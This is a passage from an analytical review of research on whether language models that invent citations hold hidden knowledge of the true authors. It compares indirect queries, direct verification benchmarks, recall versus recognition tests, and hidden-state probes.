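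Agrawal and colleagues write in their abstract that models "often accurately recall" who wrote real references. The paper gives agreement scores for real titles, but it doesn't support this claim by comparing the names the models gave with the published ones. For a famous textbook, consistent answers are probably also correct. They may not be for less famous works, and in the test by Zhong and colleagues, models got some names wrong even for the most-cited papers.

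Partial knowledge makes the score even harder to interpret, because models recall first authors better than later ones. If a model recalls only the first author of a ten-author paper and guesses the rest, the author lists it gives in different sessions will share one name out of ten. The score will be close to that of an invented reference, even though the paper exists and the first author is correct.

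### Is fabrication a problem of generation?

Agrawal and colleagues conclude from their results that fabrication is "not entirely a problem of training". If a model can identify its own inventions, they argue, the fault may lie in how it generates text, and different ways of generating text from the same model could reduce fabrication.

This is right about filtering, because GPT-4's answers contain enough information to remove most of its invented references, though its ordinary way of writing a list doesn't use that information. Questioning the model about each title before printing it would produce a shorter and more accurate list without changing the model's weights.

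But an invented title has no true authors, so the model's weights cannot contain a correct answer. Inconsistent answers show that nothing in the weights strongly favours one set of names. That is a usable sign of invention, but it does not show that the weights contained information about a real paper the model should have cited instead.

A stronger argument would need evidence that the model could have supplied a real reference each time it invented one. Invented titles that closely resemble real ones are the best candidates. "Language Models and their Applications to Information Retrieval", for example, may well be a distorted memory of the real "Language models for information retrieval". But GPT-4's answers about who wrote the distorted title had no overlap, so if the model still held the original record, asking about authorship did not bring it out.

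The model also may not notice anything in the indirect test. In each session it lists authors with no sign of doubt, and the evidence that the reference is invented appears only when someone compares the lists. A model that answers "no" when asked directly whether the reference exists does at least make a judgment itself, but it could be relying on something other than knowledge of the literature, such as the style of the title.

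A detector can often tell invented references from real ones by their surface features, without knowing any of the papers. Naser trained a classifier on 27 features of the reference text, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal name, without consulting a database or querying a model. It distinguished matched references from unmatched ones with an AUC of 0.876, and averaged 0.834 on models it had not seen in training. Invented references had fewer authors, and only 5% of them included "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones. Naser's results are not directly comparable with GPT-4's, because Agrawal and colleagues supplied only titles.

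### Direct queries on newer models

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) showed complete BibTeX entries to twelve models, most of them from 2025 and 2026, and asked whether each entry was genuine. The main set had 513 correct entries, nearly all for machine learning papers from 2021 to 2023, and 606 false ones. Some false entries described works that don't exist, while others gave wrong details for real works.

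A model needs no knowledge of the literature to reject a paper dated years in the future or written by "John Doe and Jane Smith". A false reference is harder to detect when it has a real title and venue but lists authors from a different paper. To reject it, a model has to know something about who wrote the paper with that title, or at least notice that the names don't suit the topic.

| Model | All false entries flagged | Entries with another paper's authors flagged | Correct entries flagged |
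|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 10.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 94.0% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 81.5% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 43.3% | 22.8% |
| Mistral Large | 71.6% | 34.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.0% | 52.2% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.0% | 52.2% | 55.1% |
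| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 65.7% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 71.6% | 70.2% |

The last two columns matter most here because they show that nine of the twelve models, when asked directly, could barely tell a paper's real authors from the wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, flagged 71.6% of the entries with the wrong authors, but also 70.2% of the correct entries. For each of the nine, the two figures are less than ten percentage points apart, and with at most 76 examples of each kind of error, gaps that small could be chance.

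The two Claude models clearly could tell when an entry had the wrong authors. Opus 4.7 flagged 94.0% of the entries with another paper's authors and 15.4% of the correct ones. It must have used some information that links titles to authors, though the result doesn't show how precise that information is. Recognizing a wrong author list is easier than writing the right one, and some of the substituted authors may have worked on obviously different subjects.

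One part of the experiment comes close to testing whether a model can spot its own inventions. GPT-5.1 had written most of a group of 90 false entries when told to make up plausible references. It later flagged 65.6% of that group and 41.1% of the correct entries, a real difference but too small to be of much practical use. It did better on entries that Kim and colleagues had made by altering real records, flagging 84.6% of them. An important difference from the earlier study is that GPT-5.1 was told to invent references, whereas GPT-4 invented titles when asked for existing ones.

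That group originally contained 113 entries, until an audit found that 23 of them described real papers. A model told to make up references had apparently written real ones about a fifth of the time. It may have been reproducing papers from its training data, or its titles may have been generic enough to match existing papers. The audit reclassified 27 entries in all from false to correct. Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them as false, and Opus 4.7 had flagged 8.

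### Unfamiliar papers and the wording of the question

Many models seem to treat an unfamiliar paper as an invented one. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent for some models to have seen in training. The share of real papers that GPT-5.1 flagged rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. Eight of the twelve models flagged more than 59%, but Opus 4.7 flagged 7.3% and Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12.0%.

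The two Claude models had later training cutoffs than most of the others, so they may have been trained on the recent papers. Or they may be better at withholding judgment about papers they don't know. Kim and colleagues tested whether the models could name a paper's authors from its title alone. They interpret the result for Opus 4.7 as preliminary evidence for the second explanation over the first.

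Small models show the same tendency in an extreme form. Four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters flagged more than 95% of all entries as invented, usually with a stated confidence of 0.95. They caught nearly every invented reference, but also rejected nearly every real one. Agrawal and colleagues also found weak results for small models in 2023.

The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Across four versions of the prompt, the share of correct entries that each model flagged varied by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models stayed in roughly the same order, so comparisons between them are more reliable than any single rate. A "no" from one model to one version of the question is weak evidence that a reference is invented.

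### Repeated samples

Indirect queries are one of several methods that look for disagreement among a model's answers. *HEDGE* (2025), which applies the idea to questions about images, lists others. SelfCheckGPT, which influenced the design of Agrawal and colleagues' direct queries, compares many samples from one model. Other methods reword the prompt and check whether the answer keeps the same meaning, or compare answers from different models.

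Another variant is semantic entropy, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to Farquhar and colleagues (2024). It groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. If a share q(i) of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is the sum of −q(i) × log q(i) over all groups. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and ten answers with different meanings give log 10, or about 2.3. The entropy is also 0 if the model names the same famous authors every time for an invented textbook, so this measure has the same weakness as the indirect query.

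Naser applied repetition to whole references by running each prompt three times in the test of ten models described earlier. Each prompt required at least eight references, but only to papers the model was confident existed. Of the references that appeared in only one run, 28.6% matched a real publication, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in two or three. Naser's explanation is that the training data anchor a real reference, so it recurs, while an invented one changes from run to run. This is close to the reasoning behind the indirect query.

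This kind of filter needs only one model and three runs of the same prompt. But it discards every reference that appears only once, and more than a quarter of those were real. The real references it discards are probably mostly to obscure works, which a model is less likely to list repeatedly even when it has some memory of them.

The experiment also did not test the original indirect query on these models. Naser checked whether references recurred when the models compiled their lists again, and Kim and colleagues asked for a verdict on complete entries. Neither test asked a model, in separate sessions, who wrote the titles it had invented. A newer model might answer more consistently about real works, but it might also be better at inferring a likely author for an invented one, so its AUC could be higher or lower.

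### Agreement between models

Agreement between different models is an even stronger sign that a reference is real. In Naser's data, only 16.5% of titles from a single model matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of titles from two models and 95.6% from three or more.

Some of that contrast may come from distorted titles of real papers, which are wrong but not invented in the usual sense. Naser counted each distinct wording separately, so if ten models misquoted the same title in ten ways, each version would count as a title that only one model produced.

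Agreement is also weaker evidence that a reference is real when the models are closely related. For each pair of models, Naser divided the number of titles they shared by the number that either had produced. The result was between 0.15 and 0.25 for most pairs, but 0.54 for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Models from the same developer probably share much of their training data, so they may repeat the same false reference if that data contains one. Several models could also independently invent the same plausible title.

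Two models agreeing on whether a reference is real is less informative than two models producing the same reference. They can easily give the same wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, but they are unlikely to invent the same title by chance. Kim and colleagues compared Qwen3-235B with DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 1,119 entries in their main set. The two models agreed and were right on 620 entries, agreed and were wrong on 274, and disagreed on 225. When they agreed, they were wrong almost a third of the time, mostly because both had flagged a real paper as invented.

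A recurring title is good evidence that the work exists, but weaker evidence that the listed authors are correct. Naser's scoring gives authors little weight, so the 88.9% and 95.6% may include many references with the wrong names.

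## Can a model recognise authors whom it cannot name?

Psychologists distinguish recall, in which a person produces an answer unaided, from recognition, in which the person picks it from a set of options. Zhong and colleagues interpret this difference in language models using Anderson and Bower's 1972 account of human memory. In that account, a person recalling an answer first retrieves candidates from memory and then recognises one of them as correct. A recognition test supplies the candidates, so it requires only the second step. If someone fails a recall test but passes a recognition test, the natural conclusion is that the answer was in memory and retrieval failed.

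McDaniel and Bugg (2008) considered this kind of account still viable with some modifications. However, the relation between recall and recognition isn't fixed. *When is recall higher than recognition?* describes an experiment in which people sometimes failed to recognise items that they could reproduce. Recognition can also add little to recall. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people saw four options for general-knowledge questions they had failed to answer. They chose correctly 33.7% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%.

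### A multiple-choice test of author lists

Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o one multiple-choice question about each paper in their recall test. Each question gave the paper's title and year, followed by four author lists, one of them correct. To make the wrong lists for a paper with three authors, the researchers drew nine author names at random from other test papers in the same field and divided them into three lists of three. GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter.

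Guessing gives 25% on such a test, so Zhong and colleagues corrected the scores for chance:

corrected accuracy = (raw accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

Accuracy is corrected so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 1. GPT-4o's corrected accuracy was 0.789 for papers with at most two citations, which means it picked the right authors for about 84% of them (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.789 ≈ 0.84). When it had to name the authors itself, it scored 0.009 out of 1 on the same papers.

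Across the whole sample, GPT-4o failed to recall who wrote 8,342 papers (defined as an error rate above 0.5), but it picked the right author list for 93.9% of them. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most recall failures come from a problem with retrieval rather than a lack of knowledge.

Partial credit, which only the recall score gives, does not explain the gap between the recall and multiple-choice scores. Zhong and colleagues also calculated the share of papers for which GPT-4o named every author and no one else. For papers with 129 to 256 citations, this share was about 3%, while the corrected recognition score was 0.983.

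The correction for chance depends on the assumption that a model either recognises the correct list or picks at random from all four options. Suppose it can always rule out two of the wrong lists and then picks at random between the remaining two. It will be right half the time and get a corrected score of 0.33, although it never recognised the correct list.

### Harder wrong lists

A model might pass this test by recognising one familiar name, so Zhong and colleagues repeated it with two harder kinds of wrong list. For the first, they replaced one author on the true list with a random author from the same field. For the second, they replaced one of the other authors with someone who had written other papers with the first author. If a paper had only one author, the wrong answers were three of that author's collaborators.

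| Citations | Recall | Recognition, random teams | Recognition, one random name swapped in | Recognition, one collaborator swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.009 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.528 |
| 17–32 | 0.033 | 0.925 | 0.898 | 0.655 |
| 129–256 | 0.075 | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.787 |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.271 | 0.982 | 0.940 | 0.868 |
| More than 4,096 | 0.645 | 1.000 | 0.934 | 0.945 |

The recognition scores in the table are corrected for chance. For the least-cited papers, swapping in a random name hardly changed the score, but swapping in a collaborator reduced it to 0.528, or about 65% before the correction. The collaborator swap also reduced recognition from 93.9% to 76.9% among the papers whose authors GPT-4o had failed to recall.

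The first of these changes was less demanding than it seems, because replacing a sole author with a random name from the field recreates the original question. Single-author papers make up 31.5% of the full dataset from which the sample came.

### Ways to pass without knowing the paper

Zhong and colleagues' conclusion follows only if GPT-4o could not have done this well without having stored each paper's authors. The objections below are inferences from how the wrong lists were made, and come neither from Zhong and colleagues nor from a published critique. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o used any of the cues they describe.

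First, picking the correct author list from four takes far less information than naming the authors. Imagine a field of 10,000 researchers and a single-author paper that was not in a model's training data. The model can identify the paper's specialty from its title and can list the 100 people who work in that specialty. If it names one of them as the author, it will be right 1% of the time. If it has to choose between the true author and three random people from the field, it will be right about 98% of the time, because all three will usually come from other specialties. We would therefore expect near-zero recall and near-perfect recognition from a model that has learned about the field but not about the paper.

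In the original version, GPT-4o may not have needed the title. Real co-authors tend to share a specialty, a period and often a country. A list of random names from medicine might combine a cardiologist, a dentist and a surgeon who died a century ago. When three of the four lists are mixed like this, the real team is easy to pick out.

The versions with one swapped name largely remove that cue, but they may introduce another. Suppose the true authors are Ito, Khan and Lopez, and each wrong list replaces a different one of them:

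- Ito, Khan, Lopez
- Weber, Khan, Lopez
- Ito, Rossi, Lopez
- Ito, Khan, Novak

Ito, Khan and Lopez each appear three times, while Weber, Rossi and Novak each appear once. The true list is the only one in which every name recurs, so anyone can find it by counting, without seeing the title or having heard of these people.

Counting fails only if all three wrong lists replace the same author. If the last three lists began with Weber, Rossi and Novak respectively, and all ended with Khan and Lopez, Ito would also appear just once, and nothing would distinguish the true list.

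Zhong and colleagues don't say whether they replaced the same position in all three wrong lists for a paper. If they did, counting was no help. If they chose the position separately for each list, the three choices for a three-author paper would match one time in nine in the random-name version, and one time in four in the collaborator version, where the first author always stays. Counting can't help with single-author papers in either version, or with two-author papers in the collaborator version, where only the second author can change.

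If the positions varied and the papers had the same mix of team sizes as the full dataset, counting would identify the true list for about 61% of papers in the random-name version and 44% in the collaborator version. A model that counted whenever it could and guessed otherwise would therefore get corrected scores of 0.61 and 0.44. GPT-4o scored 0.782 and 0.528 on the least-cited papers. Counting could not explain all of either result, but it could explain most of the result in the collaborator version, which was meant to be the strictest. These figures are upper limits on the effect of counting, since GPT-4o may not have counted at all.

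GPT-4o may also never have seen the least-cited papers, which were almost absent from the open training data that Zhong and colleagues searched. If it hadn't seen most of them, its 84% must come from something else. But that search had weaknesses, so this is only a reason for suspicion.

Zhong and colleagues explain that the two-stage account of memory predicts a small gap between recall and recognition when memory is very weak, because recognition then fails too. The gap should be largest for memories of middling strength and shrink again for strong ones. With random teams, the gap was 0.780 for papers with at most two citations, about 0.91 for those with 65 to 256, and 0.355 for the most cited. It shrank as predicted for the most cited papers, but only slightly for the least cited. Either GPT-4o has fairly strong memories of papers that almost nobody has cited, or it recognises their authors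 by some other means.

### What the test does establish

GPT-4o has more information about who might have written a paper than its own lists of authors show. This is probably true even of obscure papers with one author, where it can't look for a coherent team or count repeated names. If GPT-4o had guessed blindly on all single-author papers and got every other paper right, its corrected score would have equalled the share of papers with more than one author. It scored 0.789 on the least-cited papers, so it must have beaten chance on the single-author ones if they made up more than 21% of that group. They make up nearly a third of the full dataset. GPT-4o may have beaten chance by matching names to specialties, though, as in the example of the 10,000 researchers.

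The evidence for real memory is stronger for well-known papers. Accuracy in the collaborator version rose from 0.528 for the least-cited papers to 0.945 for the most cited. Counting depends on team size, not fame, and differences in team size are unlikely to explain so large a rise. A model trained on a lot of text about a paper has had the chance to learn its authors, yet for papers with 1,025 to 2,048 citations GPT-4o still recognised far more than it recalled (0.868 against 0.271). Some of its failures on such papers are probably failures to retrieve what it had learned.

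The test does not show that this is true of most failures. Most papers are obscure, and for those, knowledge of the field and cues in the options could explain much of the result.

### Experiments that could settle the question

A better test would use real teams as the wrong answers. Each wrong list would be the complete author list of another paper from the same subfield, with the same number of authors and a similar date and citation count. All four lists would then be equally coherent, and no name would appear in more than one. The closest existing evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that most models could barely tell a paper's real authors from those of another paper. Their task was also harder because the models judged each entry without alternatives to compare, so the result does not contradict the multiple-choice scores. But it shows that recognition can look much weaker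 when the wrong authors are a real team.

Researchers could also show GPT-4o the same four lists without the title. Models have done surprisingly well on other multiple-choice tests this way. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. All twelve beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a set of school science questions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on a ten-option benchmark of questions about images, with neither the image nor the question shown. The practice is now common enough that *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such tests, has three models answer each item without its question and uses the majority result.

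GPT-4o could score well without the title by using real knowledge. When Balepur and colleagues read the models' reasoning, they found some shallow tricks, such as picking the odd number out, but more often the models used relevant knowledge, for example to infer the missing question. Similarly, GPT-4o might recognise a real team because it remembers their other papers. But knowing who wrote a particular paper should raise accuracy when the title appears, so the improvement over the score without the title is the better measure of that knowledge.

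Reporting the existing results by number of authors would require no new experiments. If accuracy on the least-cited papers is much higher for teams of five than for single authors, coherence or counting is probably responsible. Replacing the same author in all three wrong lists would rule out counting.

None of these controls fully separates memory of a paper from a good guess based on its title. To tell the two apart, the researchers could add papers published after the model's training cutoff. The model can't have memorised who wrote these papers, so its accuracy on them would show how well it can guess without memory of the paper, provided that they resemble the older papers in field, team size and obscurity.

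### Words that models recognise but do not produce

Xia and colleagues ran a more careful test of this kind on ordinary words. They gave six open models 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese and asked for the word each one defined. A word counted as a failure only if a model missed it in all 21 attempts, which happened for 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones, depending on the model. The models then had to pick the word from four options. Among failures with a clear result, words they recognised outnumbered words they didn't by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

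To see how much of this was inference, Xia and colleagues replaced the right answer with a wrong word that fitted the definition fairly well. The models chose that word 27.6–41.2% of the time. They chose the right answer, when it was available, 48 to 61 percentage points more often. The researchers treat this difference as the most that specific knowledge of the word could have contributed.

Recognition could not settle the question, so they gave the model the first letter of the word it had failed to produce, without offering any options. Qwen2.5-72B had answered "isolationism" 21 times to a definition of "unilateralism". When told that the word began with "u", it answered correctly 20 times out of 20. Across all the English failures, the models succeeded 61.6% of the time with the correct first letter, 11.2% when they simply tried again, and 4.8% with a wrong first letter.

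This is good evidence that the models had these words available, as one would expect of common vocabulary, but it doesn't show how they found them. A model might retrieve a stored link between the definition and the word, or it might search its vocabulary for a word that fits both the definition and the letter. The effect almost vanished when Xia and colleagues ran the same test on 300 facts of other kinds, where the first letter brought out only 2.0% of the missing answers. Authorship is more like those facts than like the meaning of a word, so the result for words gives little reason to expect that an initial would help a model name an author it had failed to recall.

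### Facts that models recognise but do not produce

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the passage that preceded it in the source. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer ordinary questions without first reasoning at length. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as encoded if it passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four of a different set.

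Their comparison of question directions is more relevant here. A Wikipedia article might mention the band Oasis first and then the Boardwalk club, where the band played its first show. A direct question gives the band and asks for the club, and a reverse question gives the club and asks for the band. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse, and nearly all the other models also did better on direct questions. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the link in both directions but could not always produce the answer in the less familiar one. Another possibility is that the wrong options for the reverse questions were easier to eliminate.

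References may pose a similar difficulty. Most bibliographies put the authors before the title, so asking a model who wrote a given paper reverses the order in which it has often seen the two. But a paper's own first page puts the title first, and Calderon and colleagues did not test references.

The clearest evidence that a model can learn to recognise a fact before it can produce it comes from invented facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) made up 150, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten sentences about each fact and tested them during training. The models consistently learned to judge whether a proposed answer was correct before they could give the answer themselves. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their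 ability to judge them declined more slowly. General knowledge can't explain these results because the names were new, and the researchers knew exactly what the models had seen.

This kind of recognition can still mislead. Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on sentences that gave each fact a new answer. The models then produced the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked to judge, they accepted both. Their judgments seem to have depended on whether they had seen a pairing in training. If references work the same way, a model that has seen a paper attributed to the wrong people might accept both the true authors and the false ones.

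Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real facts. When asked for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked to judge scores, it accepted 80% of true ones and rejected 88% of false ones, an average of 84%. Guessing would give 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so a correction for chance similar to the one used for GPT-4o lowers the 84% to 68%. The corrected gap between judging and producing is 18 percentage points, compared with 78 for GPT-4o when tested on who wrote papers with at most two citations.

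## Can internal states rank the right author above the one the model names?

A multiple-choice question shows all the options at once, so a model can sometimes find the right author list by comparing the lists. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model a question with one candidate answer at a time and scoring each answer. Some scores came from the model's token probabilities, and one came from its hidden states. If the hidden states rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the probabilities do, the model holds information that its output doesn't fully use.

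### K and K*

K is the share of right-wrong pairs that a score puts in the right order. For one question, Gekhman and colleagues pair every correct answer with every wrong one and count the pairs in which the correct answer scores strictly higher:

K = pairs in the right order / all pairs

K* is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. A question can have several correct answers, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and a model that knows the fact should rank all of them above the wrong ones. K is much like an AUC, except that it only compares answers to the same question. The researchers average both measures over all questions.

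K depends on the score. Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores, which draw only on token probabilities. The first, answer probability, is the probability that the model writes the answer. It shrinks as answers get longer, so the second, length-normalised probability, takes its nth root for an answer of n tokens. The third is the model's own judgment. The researchers showed the model the question and the proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and compared the probabilities of the replies "correct" and "incorrect".

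The internal score comes from a probe on the model's hidden state after the model processes the question and answer. Under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher average K than any external score, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

### A worked example

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the measure with a question they asked Gemma-2-9B: "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

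| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | Model's own judgment | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
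| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By answer probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so K is 3/8. By the model's own ratings, "Volvo" ranks above two wrong answers, and "Volvo Buses" ranks above three and ties with "BMW Group", but a tie doesn't count as a win. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K and K* are both 1.

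The probe's scores are useful for ranking the answers, but even the highest is only 0.465. Judging each answer separately, with the usual cut-off of 0.5, would therefore reject all six.

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, and more attempts would hardly have helped. If the answer is three tokens long, a length-normalised probability of 0.001 means the whole answer has a probability of 0.001³, or about one in a billion.

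### Questions, candidates and the probe

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions each. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database, and covered four relations: a work's author, a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer and a musician's record label. Each question has one clear answer among many possible ones. The researchers left out occupations, for example, because a model can do well by guessing common ones.

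Each model answered each question once by picking the most likely token at every step, and then 1,000 more times by sampling tokens according to their probabilities. The 1,000 samples covered nearly everything the models were likely to say. When Mistral answered author questions, the last 200 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability covered. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the answer recorded in Wikidata, so the researchers added it.

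Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, labelled each answer right or wrong. Simple text matching would have found only 35% of the correct author answers, because names take many forms. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, the labelling model missed almost no correct answers, but about 6% of the author answers it accepted were wrong. Such errors matter more for K* than for K, because a single wrong label can change K* from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

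Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, 500 on each relation, all of which the model had answered correctly. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer that the model had produced under a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. They chose this method because a probe trained on the model's ordinary right and wrong answers might learn only to separate questions the model can answer from questions it can't. Training on a right and a wrong answer to the same question should teach the probe to tell the answers apart.

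The training and test questions also had no people, works or companies in common. To check that the probe wasn't using facts from its training set, the researchers trained six other classifiers on the words of each question and answer, or on the model's initial representation of those words, before any layer had processed them. On a test where guessing gives 50%, these classifiers got between 49.1% and 50.9%, while the probe got 64.0%. The probe must therefore have used something the model had computed, though it was still wrong about 36.0% of individual answers.

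### How large the gap was

The probe gave a higher average K than the best external score for all three models on all four relations, and all twelve differences were statistically significant, including the three for author questions. The average relative gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, or 40% overall. The gap would be 40% if, for example, the probe ordered 70% of pairs correctly and the best external score ordered 50% correctly.

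The model's own judgment of an answer was always the best external score. Llama's gap was small because it judged answers well, not because it was likely to write the right ones. Much of the information that seems hidden in Llama can therefore be obtained by proposing an answer and asking Llama whether it is right.

The relative gap would be a little smaller for the full set of questions. Gekhman and colleagues dropped about 8% of questions because every sampled answer was correct, leaving no wrong answers to compare. If those questions counted as K = 1 for both scores, the averages in the example above would rise from 0.70 to about 0.72 and from 0.50 to 0.54, and the gap would fall from 40% to 34%.

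### Right answers that the models never wrote

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about one in six of these (the 9% of all questions mentioned earlier), once the researchers had added the right answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

Luck can't explain that rate. Across the three models, the 1,270 questions about spouses drew 311,324 distinct wrong answers, about 245 per question. If the probe had ranked the answers at random, it would have put the right one first in fewer than one question in 200.

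The other five-sixths of these questions show no sign of complete hidden knowledge. The model may not have stored the fact, or it may have stored it in a form that this probe couldn't read. The probe may also have ranked the right answer above most of the wrong ones, which would raise K but not K*.

The researchers also counted questions that met stricter conditions: no correct answer in 1,000 attempts, a probability below 0.01 for the right answer, and K* = 1. These made up 7.2% of questions. It isn't clear why this is lower than 9%, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 or more would almost always appear in 1,000 attempts.

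### Choosing among a thousand answers

A system could write many answers and print the one that a probe ranks first. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the same questions, and the table gives the percentage that each method got right.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent of the 1,000 answers | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
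| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, right answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Any correct answer among the 1,000 | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. Its accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points higher than that of picking the answer with the highest probability, which requires no probe. The table also has no row for the model's own judgment, the strongest external score in the main experiment, so it doesn't show whether a system needs access to hidden states to get this gain.

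When the samples included a correct answer, the probe picked one only a little more than half the time (23.7 out of 44.3). Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the correct answers it did not pick were lucky guesses. That is plausible, because 1,000 attempts will sometimes include the right name even if nothing in the model links it to the question.

The researchers had to supply the right answer to get the 32.0% accuracy, so no one could reach it in practice. It shows how much more accurate the probe could be if the model generated more of the right answers that the probe would pick out.

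Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one percentage point from the probe. One reason is that K counts every pair of correct and wrong answers, while this task depends only on which answer comes first. For a question with two correct answers (R) and three wrong ones (W), the order W, R, R, W, W has a higher K (4/6) than R, W, W, W, R (3/6), even though it puts a wrong answer first.

### Ranking rival answers and classifying single statements

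Earlier work mostly trained probes to say whether a single statement was true. A simple model of a probe's score shows why that is weaker evidence that a model has stored a fact. Suppose the score is a sum of three parts:

score(q, a) = f(q) + g(a) + h(q, a)

Here f(q) depends only on the question, such as how famous the book is, and g(a) depends only on the answer, such as how familiar the author's name is. Only h(q, a) depends on whether this author wrote this book. A probe that classifies single statements can do well with f alone, like the earlier probe that detected only fame. When a probe ranks several answers to one question, f is the same for all of them and cancels out.

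Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on a model's hidden states to detect false statements, and other researchers soon did similar work. Many of these studies used false statements that researchers had made up. Gekhman and colleagues point out that models often assign such statements low probability, so a classifier may learn to detect improbable text instead of falsehood. Servedio and colleagues (2025) also criticised earlier studies for relying on unrealistic synthetic data, and built a set of more plausible true and false statements.

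A probe can even predict whether a model will answer correctly without using that model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states recorded while a model processed a question. In standard tests, probes that used a different model's hidden states predicted the first model's accuracy about as well as probes that used its own. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. Their probes measure something like f(q), which reflects how hard a question is but can't pick out its answer.

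Classifiers also do badly when a wrong answer is strongly linked to the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates these errors from ones that have little to do with the subject. For the strongly linked errors, methods based on hidden states had an AUC of only about 0.48 to 0.69 on the Llama model tested. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. GPT-4 probably made this kind of error when it named John W. Tukey as the author of an invented book on exploratory data analysis.

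Some early work did compare answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues cite Burns and colleagues, whose method compared a statement with its own negation. Both statements have the same subject, so its fame can't distinguish them, but the method tests a single claim rather than choosing between rival names. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues used a probe to choose among a model's repeated answers, which improved accuracy on every task they examined. In some cases, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the model had no preference for the right answer, because it was mostly wrong or spread its answers over several options.

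Gekhman and colleagues added a direct comparison of hidden states with several external scores on the same candidates, and a test of answers that the model had never written. They also question the usual way of training such probes, which is to label a model's own answers right or wrong, as Orgad and colleagues did. They warn that a probe trained this way may partly learn f(q), but they did not test whether this affects the results.

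### Plausible answers and true ones

Ranking removes f(q) but not g(a). A probe might prefer the right author because the name belongs to a real, established writer, while some wrong candidates are names the model garbled or made up. This could matter most for the 9% of questions where the researchers added the right answer, since right answers come from a database of real people and works.

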